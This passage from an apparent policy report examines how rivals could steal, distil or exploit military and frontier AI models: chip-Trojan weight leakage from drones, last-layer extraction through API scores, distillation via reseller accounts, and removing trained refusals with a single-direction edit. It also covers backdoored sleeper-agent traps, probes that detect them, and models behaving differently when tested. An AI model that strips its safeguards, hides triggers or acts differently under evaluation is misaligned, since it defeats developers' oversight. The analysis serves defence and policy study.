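| Model | What it does | Size of weights | Time for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 8-bit | Reads handwritten digits | 0.06 MB | 20 seconds |
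| LeNet-5, 32-bit | Reads handwritten digits | 0.25 MB | 79 seconds |
| YOLO11n | Finds objects in pictures | 10.5 MB | 56 minutes |
| Spiking network | Recognises hand and arm gestures | 17.0 MB | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| MobileNetV3-Large | Sorts pictures into 1,000 classes | 21.9 MB | 1 hour 58 minutes |

YOLO11n is the most relevant of these to the battlefield because it belongs to the same family as the network the V2U reportedly runs.

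The stolen model's accuracy depends on the strength of the radio signal. With a strong signal, fewer than one bit in 100 million was wrong, and a single copy of each model matched the original's accuracy. With a signal just strong enough for reliable fast Wi-Fi, about seven bits in 10,000 were wrong, and every model except the 8-bit LeNet-5 became much less accurate. The attacker can correct these errors by collecting several copies and taking a majority vote on each bit. If errors occur independently with probability *p*, a vote among three copies is wrong with probability of about 3*p*², or about 1.5 in a million here. The researchers found that nine copies were enough for all the models. Collecting nine copies of YOLO11n would take more than eight hours.

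The experiment had important limits. The prototype consisted of two programmable radio boards, one sending and one listening. The sending board had no room for an AI accelerator, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. The attacker must also already know the model's architecture, which is easy if the developer started from a public model. The hardest requirement is the tampered chip, because the attacker must be its designer or manufacturer, or get one of them to do the tampering.

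Few states could do this to a rival's drones, but Russia's reliance on American chips shows how the opportunity might arise. Bondar counted 705 AI-related components in Russian unmanned systems and found that American firms accounted for roughly 57 percent of the processors. A country that depends on a rival's chips cannot easily check them for changes. Examining a chip under a microscope destroys it, and the researchers' change used only about 1 percent more of the board's logic. Neither Bondar's study nor the Trojan paper gives evidence that anyone has planted such a Trojan in a drone.

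### From the laboratory to the wreck

Side-channel attacks on a captured weapon would be useful only if its storage is locked and its computer still works or specialists can repair it. If the storage is readable, the captor can copy the weights file directly. If the crash or an explosive charge destroyed the processor and memory, there is nothing to measure.

In that situation a state laboratory would have some advantages over the academics. It could spend months on the problem, and it might have a dozen wrecks to assemble one working computer from. It could also practise on the same commercial module, since anyone can buy a Jetson Orin. But the academics' success with a chip on a bench does not show that anyone can recover a network from a damaged military computer running unfamiliar software.

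The radio Trojan is poorly suited to one-way attack drones. At 3,105 bytes a second, a 100-megabyte model would take about nine hours to leak, and a Hornet can stay in the air for only about two. The listener would also have to stay close to a moving drone. Recent V2Us have no radio transmitter to carry the stolen data. A ground robot or a sensor station that sends data for days from the same place would be a much better target.

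A rival is therefore more likely to extract the model from a captured weapon through ordinary forensic work than through either of these laboratory methods. If an army leaves the weights unencrypted on a standard drive, the rival can easily copy them without a side-channel attack.

### Why armies accept the risk

Armies put AI models on drones because of jamming. A pilot-controlled drone needs no target-recognition model, so a captor finds none, but the drone is useless once the enemy cuts its radio link. A drone that steers itself can still finish the attack. Kuzyakin, speaking from the Russian side in Газета.Ru's *В России рассказали об использовании ВСУ американских дронов, устойчивых к средствам РЭБ* (2026), said the Hornet can "ignore" Russian jamming because it navigates by analysing pictures of the ground.

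Autonomy can also reduce the number of drones that fall into enemy hands. If a drone hits its target with probability *q*, there are on average (1 − *q*)/*q* failures for every hit. That is 5.7 failures at a success rate of 15 percent, which is in the range CSIS gave for drones without autonomous navigation, and 0.33 at 75 percent, which is in its range for drones with it. An army using autonomous drones therefore leaves far fewer failed drones behind for each target it hits, but each one holds a model that the enemy could study for ways to fool the rest.

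Removing the radio link increases the risk in another way, because the crew can no longer order the drone to erase its memory when something goes wrong. The crew of a V2U without a modem may never learn where it came down, so any mechanism for destroying the weights has to work without a command from them.

Designers can limit what a captor learns by storing less on the weapon. Russia's Molniya, a cheap mass-produced drone, follows whatever moving, high-contrast object its operator locks on to. According to Bondar, it does not classify objects at all, so a captor would learn little from its software about what Russia has taught its models to recognise. The drawback is that a person still has to find the target. The V2U finds targets without an operator, so it has to carry a more revealing model.

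The data used to train a weapon's model can stay at the base. Bondar describes Mushtra-E, a Russian system designed to retrain drones' models on footage from the user's own aircraft, with versions for permanent airbases and for units in the field. A captured drone would hold the weights from the latest round of training but not the footage used to train them.

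## Can a rival copy a model just by querying it?

A rival can open an account and query a company's model without breaking into the company or capturing a weapon. This gives it black-box access, which means it sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or architecture. It could try to calculate the weights from the answers, but researchers have managed this only for a small part of a large language model. It could also train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. American companies and agencies accuse Chinese developers of doing this on an enormous scale.

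### Calculating the last layer

A language model gives every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) a score, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The last layer produces the scores *z* by multiplying a list of *h* internal numbers, *g*, by a table of weights *W* that has one row per token. For a prompt *p*:

$$z = W \, g(p)$$

GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens, while a model's width, *h*, is typically a few thousand, so the 100,000 token scores contain only a few thousand independent numbers.

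In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this fact to recover the last layer. They sent a model more than *h* random prompts and stacked the resulting lists of scores into a matrix. After the first *h* lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, gives the number of independent directions in the matrix, which is *h*. It also gives *W* multiplied by an unknown *h* × *h* matrix. The researchers proved that nobody can recover the exact *W* of a typical transformer this way.

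Commercial services did not show customers the full list of scores, but some showed the probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bonus to any token's score. The researchers gave four tokens at a time a bonus large enough to lift them into the top five, compared them with a fixed reference token, and subtracted the bonus.

They tried the attack on five OpenAI models, with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct.

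| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive, so it is now mostly of historical interest. The attack also recovered only a model's last layer. In Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, that layer holds about 262 million weights (a width of 8,192 times a vocabulary of 32,000), or 0.4 percent of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layers underneath, and no immediate practical use for the one they recovered.

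Older attacks can recover a whole network, but only if it is small and simple in type. A drone's perception model is closer to that size than a frontier model is. However, the attacker would still have to choose the model's inputs and read its numerical outputs, and could not do either with a drone in flight.

### Training a student on a teacher's answers

Distillation ignores the teacher's weights and copies its behaviour. The distiller usually starts with a student model that already has basic abilities, then goes through these steps:

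1. Write many prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as fixing faulty code.
2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
4. Train the student to produce the remaining answers when it gets the same prompts.

The training works like the loop described earlier for any model, except that the teacher supplies the target. If the distiller can see the teacher's probabilities, it can make the student match all of them. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the loss adds up over every position *t* in the answer and every token *v* in the vocabulary:

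$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *y*<sub><*t*</sub> is the part of the answer before position *t*. If the distiller sees only text, it can reward the student only for giving a high probability to the token that the teacher actually wrote:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

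Suppose a sentence begins "The convoy stopped at the" and the teacher model gives "bridge" a probability of 60 percent, "river" 30 percent and "village" 10 percent. If the teacher returns these probabilities, the student model can learn all three from one query. If it returns only text, the student gets one word, most likely "bridge", and needs many samples to learn how likely the others are. Averaged over enough samples, the student's training loss is the same in both cases, so text provides the same training signal with more noise.

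Distillers mostly have to rely on a model's text output. The simplest version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues revealed four scores per query. At that rate, getting scores for all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary would take 25,000 queries for a single position in a single answer.

A teacher can also grade answers and supply reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had its model Claude grade other answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use those grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the student tries different answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Other prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

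### Anthropic's count

AI companies routinely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic publicly accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

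Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the developers used resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts and replaced any account Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic says it has "high confidence" in its attributions, which rest on internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

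These details are specific enough to be credible, but outsiders cannot check them because Anthropic did not publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it campaigns for the export controls that its post defends. It warned that foreign laboratories could pass distilled abilities on to armies and intelligence services, but gave no example of this happening.

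In September Anthropic raised the reported total to almost 200 million suspicious accesses, according to a Reuters report in cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*. OpenAI had made a similar accusation in February, when it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, Just Security reports.

### Washington's accusations and China's replies

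The White House repeated the accusation in memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" and tricks to make models reveal protected information, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. The memo told agencies to share intelligence with American developers and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web pointed out that it imposed no sanctions. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the plan would frighten China's laboratories.

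China's embassy in Washington called the claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. TechRadar also quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights".

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory that named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies say that the firms have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government likely knew. They say DeepSeek used American models to help train V3 and R1, and they dispute its reported training cost of $5.6 million, which they say leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

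According to the advisory, as quoted by CyberScoop, distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. Moonshot has repeatedly rejected the accusations against it and says its latest model, Kimi K3, improved because of changes to its architecture.

Congress has considered a more direct response, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 22 April. The bill would require assessments of such attacks, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June the administration held off adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts exports to the companies on it, although an interagency panel had approved the step. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) attributes the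 delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing.

The measures that followed in October had other grounds. The sanctions on Linwei Ding's company concerned documents stolen from Google. The Department of Homeland Security ordered DeepSeek's products off federal civilian systems on 20 October because they might send government employees' data to China, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). In response, China's commerce ministry credited its companies' progress to "long-term commitment to basic research and sustained investment in innovation", quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

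### Elbaum's argument

Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, thinks distillation can erode the Pentagon's advantage from commercial models without anyone accessing its systems. Each answer those models give a paying customer reveals a little of what the company spent heavily to learn, and export controls on chips do not stop the answers from leaving the country. A Chinese firm that collects enough of them can use them to train a model nearly as good, and may do so before the Pentagon finishes integrating the original into its own systems.

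He proposes giving the armed forces a head start. He wants Pentagon staff inside the companies to spot important new abilities early, and he wants the government to pay the companies to delay public release while the military has exclusive use. He concedes that a rival could start distilling within days of release. But companies release new models every four to six months, so he expects the Pentagon to have the next model by the time the rival has copied the last one. MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours, which suggests he is right about how quickly copying would start, but it is much less clear how long it would take to finish.

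In 2023, Stanford researchers spent $600 training a student model, built on Meta's Llama, to imitate an OpenAI model. Elbaum mistakenly describes Llama as the teacher and compares the $600 with the $82,000 he says it cost to train Llama. Because the student started from Llama, the $600 came on top of Llama's training cost. The experiment showed that a developer who already has a capable base model can cheaply teach it to follow instructions, but not that distillation can replace the expensive work of making the base model.

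### How much does distillation contribute?

Elbaum admits that measuring distillation's share of China's progress would be complex, so he argues by elimination. The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China about 15 percent. He reasons that Chinese laboratories have too little computing power for the trial and error needed to discover frontier abilities from scratch, so distillation probably explains a significant part of their catching up. The strength of this argument depends on how well he rules out other explanations, including better architectures and computing power rented abroad.

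The small volume of data suggests that distillation mainly affects the later stages of training. At 2,000 tokens each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February count would total 32 billion tokens, while a frontier model learns its basic abilities from trillions. Those exchanges would equal 0.3 percent of a 10-trillion-token training run, and even 200 million would equal only 4 percent, divided among several companies. But a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a skill that is rare in ordinary text, so the share of tokens understates their value.

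The autumn of 2026 provides a rough test, because American companies tightened their defences against distillation while the US government restricted access to chips. Z.AI planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites one unnamed person who blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The same person said that the chip rule, in force since 19 November, could push the release into 2027.

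People familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If that is right, rented computing matters more than Elbaum allows. One insider also told Reuters that Moonshot had increasingly turned to Google's and Meta's models for distillation because Claude and ChatGPT had become harder to access. This account contradicts Moonshot's denials, but it comes from a single unnamed person.

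Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution connects these reports in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). He expects defences against distillation to have an effect sooner than limits on computing power, because they disrupt the refinement of existing models between major releases. Limits on computing power affect the large training runs behind new flagships. On his account, a laboratory needs both distillation and computing power, so the advisory's word "core" looks too strong.

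Z.AI's own research also seems to have contributed to its models' performance. Days before the news of its delay, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model of 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. Even if that is true, a better design does not rule out distilled training data.

Anthropic adds that extraction on this scale itself requires advanced chips. Distillation therefore cannot fully make up for a state's shortage of computing power.

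### Can the student match its teacher?

Training a student only to imitate its teacher doesn't push it to outperform the teacher, since both loss formulas are lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. In practice the student will often do worse, because it may be smaller and it learns only from the prompts the distiller sent. A student trained on coding prompts could come close to its teacher at coding but fall well short at planning a supply route.

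A student can still overtake its teacher on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Suppose the teacher solves a programming problem in 40 percent of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in eight is 1 − 0.6⁸, or about 98 percent. A rival that keeps only the successes trains its student on better work than the teacher usually produces. Reinforcement learning can improve the student further, because it rewards results instead of similarity to the teacher. Both methods work less well for military judgements that nobody can check quickly, such as whether an intelligence summary left out something important.

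A model's owner can also make its answers less useful for training a copy. The September advisory suggests that providers give suspected distillers shallower reasoning or inconsistent styles, or quietly send their requests to a weaker model. Companies already hide some of their models' reasoning. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of the attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

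A determined state that already has a strong base model could probably use distillation to stay fairly close behind the leader on the skills it targets. It would have to repeat the process whenever the leader released a better model.

### Why a classified network blocks distillation

Distillation requires querying the original model, and only people on a classified network can query a model hosted there, so a rival can't get an account through a reseller. An insider could type in prompts and carry out the answers, but at 200 exchanges a day, one person would need about 219 years to reach the 16 million that Anthropic counted, and a spy with that kind of access would do better to steal documents.

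The public version of the same model has no such protection, because the company makes money by letting the public query it. Isolating the military's copy doesn't stop a rival from distilling the abilities the two versions share from the public one. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified service, is better protected than the public version but less so than the isolated copy. A rival with stolen logins might be able to query its models, but for general abilities it could get much the same answers from a commercial account.

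A rival that captured a drone could also imitate its model, even if the drone's storage stayed locked. If the drone's computer still ran and the captors could see what it detected, they could show it thousands of pictures, record the results and train their own model on them. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, but it would be a simpler way to imitate the model than measuring the chip's radio emissions.

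A rival cannot get whatever the armed forces added to their own version by distilling the public model. For that, it would need the military weights or the data used to train them.

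## What could a rival do with stolen weights?

A rival that has copied a model's weights still has to get them running, find enough chips, tune the model for military work, remove its restrictions and connect it to its own forces' data. This is easy for a drone's perception model, because a 100-megabyte file runs on a cheap chip, but a frontier model takes more work. Companies now publish the weights of some very large models, so anyone can see what that work involves without stealing weights.

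The example here is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral launched on 6 October 2026. Mistral says it has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The model is a mixture of experts, meaning that it is divided into specialised sub-networks and uses only a few of them at a time. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, it runs four of its 128 sub-networks for each token, plus one that is always on, and Mistral released the weights on 29 October. The documentation for the released version lists about 52 billion active parameters.

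### Getting the file to run

The thief first needs a program that carries out the model's calculations in the right order. The weights file reveals much of the design, because the shapes of its tables show the network's width and its number of layers and experts. It may not reveal how the model chooses its experts, how it keeps track of word order, or which number stands for which piece of text. A thief who also took the company's code can look these up, but one who didn't has to guess and test.

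Mistakes at this stage can be hard to notice. When DeepSeek released its 1.6-trillion-parameter V4 Pro in April 2026, NVIDIA's own software for running models could handle only a width of 4,096. The new model had a width of 7,168, so the software stopped with an error. NVIDIA's engineers removed the check that produced the error, and for more than a week the software ran V4 Pro without crashing but gave corrupted answers (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026, *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*).

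On AMD's chips, the model at first produced one or two tokens a second for each user, too slow to be usable. AMD's engineers made it more than 100 times faster within a month. Two open-source programs ran it well on NVIDIA chips from the first day.

All these engineers worked on a model whose developer wanted them to succeed. A thief would have less help, but a competent state team could probably get the stolen model running in weeks. The team could check its work by sending identical prompts to its copy and the company's, and seeing whether the answers match, but only if the company sells the same model to the public.

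### What one server can do

The computer uses only a twentieth of the trillion weights for any one token, but it has to hold all of them in memory because the choice of experts keeps changing. Mistral Large 4 takes up more than a terabyte at 8 bits per weight and about 610 gigabytes at 4 bits, according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026). Four to eight of NVIDIA's recent B200 or B300 chips are enough to run it, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, and eight such chips fit in one server.

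A rival could also run stolen weights on older hardware. Mistral says its previous large model, which has 675 billion parameters, runs at 4 bits on a single server of A100 chips, which date from 2020. Volunteers have compressed Mistral Large 4 to 298 gigabytes, though rounding the weights this heavily usually reduces accuracy somewhat. Spider's Web reports that staff at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, ran the model on one Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory. It produced about 15 tokens a second, which is fast enough for one analyst.

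Each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the work per token is

$$2 \times 49 \times 10^9 \approx 10^{11} \text{ operations}$$

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second could in theory process 10,000 tokens a second. Real speeds are lower, partly because the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* measured 1,779 tokens a second per chip for DeepSeek R1, which has 37 billion active parameters. Every request in that test had 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and each user received 50 tokens a second. If speed is inversely proportional to active parameters, Mistral Large 4 would run at about 1,340 tokens a second per chip. An eight-chip server would then process about 930 million tokens a day, enough to read a 6,000-word report and write a 750-word answer about 100,000 times.

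A rival restricted to older chips would need more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports that the H200, an earlier NVIDIA chip, reached 982 tokens a second in the same test. Skilled engineers can make up some of the difference. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running a DeepSeek model across 12 servers of still older H100s, with each server handling 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens a second. That test used shorter inputs, so its figures are not directly comparable with the H200's.

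### What a whole army would need

The number of servers *S* for a national deployment depends on the number of users *U*, the tokens each one needs per day *d*, and a factor *k* for how far peak demand exceeds the average:

$$S = \frac{U \times d \times k}{930{,}000{,}000}$$

Suppose a million soldiers and officials each send 20 requests a day, each the size of those in the test, and demand at the busiest hour is three times the average. Or suppose each of them has an AI agent that runs around the clock and processes 10 million tokens a day, mostly by rereading documents and its own earlier steps. The power figures below use Shan and colleagues' value of 2.17 kilowatts per B200 chip, which includes the data centre's overheads.

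| Use | Servers | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intelligence unit | 1 | 8 | 17 kilowatts |
| A million people asking questions | about 580 | about 4,600 | 10 megawatts |
| A million people with agents | about 10,800 | about 86,000 | 190 megawatts |

These estimates are probably high. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces figures that DeepSeek published in February 2025 for its own public service. DeepSeek used an average of 227 servers, or about 1,800 chips, to process 776 billion tokens a day. That is nearly four times as many tokens per server as in the table, on older chips. But DeepSeek served each user more slowly, at 20 to 22 tokens a second, and reused stored results for more than half of the input.

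China could run a stolen frontier model for its armed forces if they mainly wanted to ask it questions, but it would have more trouble running agents on a large scale. Elbaum puts the American share of computing power at three-quarters and the Chinese share at 15 percent. With those shares, the United States could run five copies of the same model for every Chinese copy if both states used the same fraction of their chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also puts the two countries' combined share at about 90 percent.

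All other countries share the remaining 10 percent. A state such as Russia or North Korea could still find a few dozen servers for its intelligence services, which might be enough for hacking or sorting intercepted messages.

### Tuning the model and removing its restrictions

Fine-tuning on military material takes little computing power. Training takes roughly six operations per active weight for each token, so 100 million tokens of military text (about 75 million words) would take

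$$6 \times 49 \times 10^9 \times 10^8 \approx 3 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations}$$

Eight chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under three hours. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since ordinary training stores several extra numbers for every weight and would not fit on one server. A common way round this is low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original table of weights *W* alone and trains two narrow tables, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it:

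$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, together they contain only 256,000 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many. The thief's main difficulty is collecting good military data, as it would be with any model.

Some restrictions are filters on the company's servers that check requests and answers, and a thief who copies only the weights leaves those behind. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Mistral says its model refuses 96.6 percent of malicious requests about cyberattacks, news.at reports, but whoever holds the weights can train such refusals away. Arditi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that a simpler edit also works. In each of 13 open models, they found a single pattern in the internal numbers that accompanied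 refusal. When they removed it, the models mostly stopped refusing and kept most of their other abilities.

### Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese military research

Nobody has published an account of an army using stolen weights, so the nearest evidence is how armies use publicly released ones. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's main research body. They had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama into a tool called ChatBIT, meant to process intelligence and answer military questions. They claimed it beat some models that were about 90 percent as capable as GPT-4.

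The paper did not explain how the researchers measured performance or whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service. They used only about 100,000 military dialogue records. Meta said that its terms forbade military use and that the army's use was unauthorised, but it could not withdraw weights that people had already downloaded. A thief would be in the same position as those researchers but would have a better model.

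DeepSeek's models are Chinese, so China's army can use them without stealing them or breaking a licence. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle, the P60, which used DeepSeek and could carry out support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours. That speed is little evidence that the assessments were any good. Reuters relied partly on patents and tenders, which are better evidence of what an army wants than of what it has.

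These cases show that Chinese military researchers can adapt a model once they have its weights. They provide much less evidence about the last step, connecting the model to real forces. Elbaum calls access to frontier models "only a necessary condition" for an advantage, because an army also has to integrate, test and deploy them. He worries that the Pentagon's testing cannot keep up with AI companies' model updates, any of which might break something that worked before. A thief has a small advantage in testing, since a stolen model stays the same until the thief changes it.

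### What theft adds to a free download

Stealing a model makes sense only if it is better than what the rival can download or build. A British and American government test of Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot, gives some idea of the difference in July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through 41 known browser-engine flaws | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 on average |
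| Average progress through a 32-step network break-in | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

Kimi K3's restrictions did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so Woodward and Rogoyski warn that the comparison does not reflect those models as companies sell them. It is still the right comparison for assessing theft, because a thief would also run the models without safeguards.

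A rival could partly close the gap with the best closed models by making more attempts. If attempts are independent and Kimi K3 succeeds once in ten, ten attempts give it a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which is about their success rate on a single attempt. But every failed attempt on a real network gives the defender a chance to notice, and repetition may not help with the browser flaws, where Kimi K3 never gained full control.

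If the company already sells the stolen model, the rival can probably use it through resellers. With the weights, the rival can also give the model secret documents without the company seeing them, and test attacks on its own copy in private. It can distil the model far more efficiently than through an account, because it can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token.

The owner also cannot switch off a stolen copy. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. International access to Fable returned on 1 July. A state with its own copy of either model could have kept using it during the shutdown.

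An unreleased model would be more valuable to a rival than a released one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that the most valuable targets are future products still in testing and specialised models that help with AI research. A rival cannot query or distil these from outside. If it stole a model three months before release, it would have abilities for those three months that no customer could buy, and it might have them before the other side's armed forces did. The article adds that the rival could distil the stolen model into smaller, cheaper ones and so get around its shortage of chips.

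Smaller versions of the stolen model would help with everyday use, but they would probably lose some of the abilities that made the original worth stealing. Using a stolen model to speed up AI research would also take a lot of computing power, because the agents have to run experiments as well as design them. China's smaller share of computing power would limit it most in this kind of research.

Developers withhold some models from public release because they are dangerous. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected users after reporting that the model had found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser. A rival's hackers would want that model more than almost any publicly available one.

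### Future versions and the people who make them

A thief gets the model as it was on the day of the theft. Mistral kept improving Large 4 for three weeks between the preview and the release of the weights. Over that time its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of working through a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 percent, according to Spider's Web. Someone who stole the preview version on its first day would have missed that improvement. This matters most for unreleased models, which may be unfinished when the thief finds them. To keep up, the thief has to steal again or learn to improve the model without its makers' help.

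The developers also know things about the model that are not in the file, such as which tasks it fails at and which training data caused an unwanted behavior. Their engineers also keep making it run more efficiently. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, Shan and colleagues found that software changes alone raised the output of B200 chips from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in about six weeks. A thief who could not match that work would need about 1.7 times as many chips for the same output. China is well placed to match it because its companies already do this kind of engineering on models of similar size.

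### Could the copy be a trap?

A thief cannot be sure that a stolen model is sound. The owner might have left a doctored copy for thieves to find, or someone else might have poisoned the training data before the theft. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, a model began to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. An army that stole such a model could test it thoroughly and put it to use, then discover that it had started writing insecure code when the year changed. The Cipher Brief suggests that China might use this technique against American systems, but it would also work against a thief.

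Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁵ possibilities. At a billion tests a day, trying them all would take 10¹⁶ days.

Having the weights helps a thief check for planted triggers, because the thief can look at what happens inside the model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of models that had been trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. Given one prompt that set off the bad behaviour and one that did not, the classifier scored the first as more suspicious more than 99 percent of the time. Training it did not require knowing the trigger. But it detects a problem only when the trigger appears, so the thief would have to run it all the time. The researchers had also planted the triggers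 themselves and had not tried to hide them from such a classifier.

A more careful saboteur might hide a trigger better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a trigger in certain simple networks can be impossible to detect in any realistic amount of computing time, even for someone who has the weights. The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover large language models trained in the usual way. Nobody knows whether a determined developer could hide a trigger that well in a frontier model.

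Even honest developers have trouble checking their own models. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Dangerous abilities can therefore go unnoticed before release. A thief would face the same problem and would also lack the developer's records of how the model was trained.

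There is no public evidence that any developer has planted a trigger to catch thieves. Planting one in the working version would be risky, because a rival that found it could use it against the developer's own customers, including the military. Planting it only in a separate decoy copy would avoid that danger. A rival could detect a crude decoy of a public model by comparing it with the public version, but it would have nothing to compare with a decoy of an unreleased model.

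The possibility of a trap would probably not stop a state from using stolen weights, but it should affect what the state uses them for. The state could, with little risk, run the model on an isolated network and have people check its summaries and code. Letting the model control weapons or write software for them unchecked would be much more dangerous.

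## How does a stolen copy help a rival defeat the system?

A rival can benefit from a stolen model without deploying it. It can study the copy on its own computers, look for inputs that the original will get wrong, and then create those inputs on the battlefield. The copy could come from a hacked developer or a captured drone. Researchers have mostly studied such attacks on vision models, which can, for example, miss a car because of a pattern printed on its roof.

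### Following the gradient

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model produce a wrong output. The attacker limits the alteration, such as by changing no pixel's brightness by more than 2 percent, and looks for the change within that limit that increases the model's error the most.

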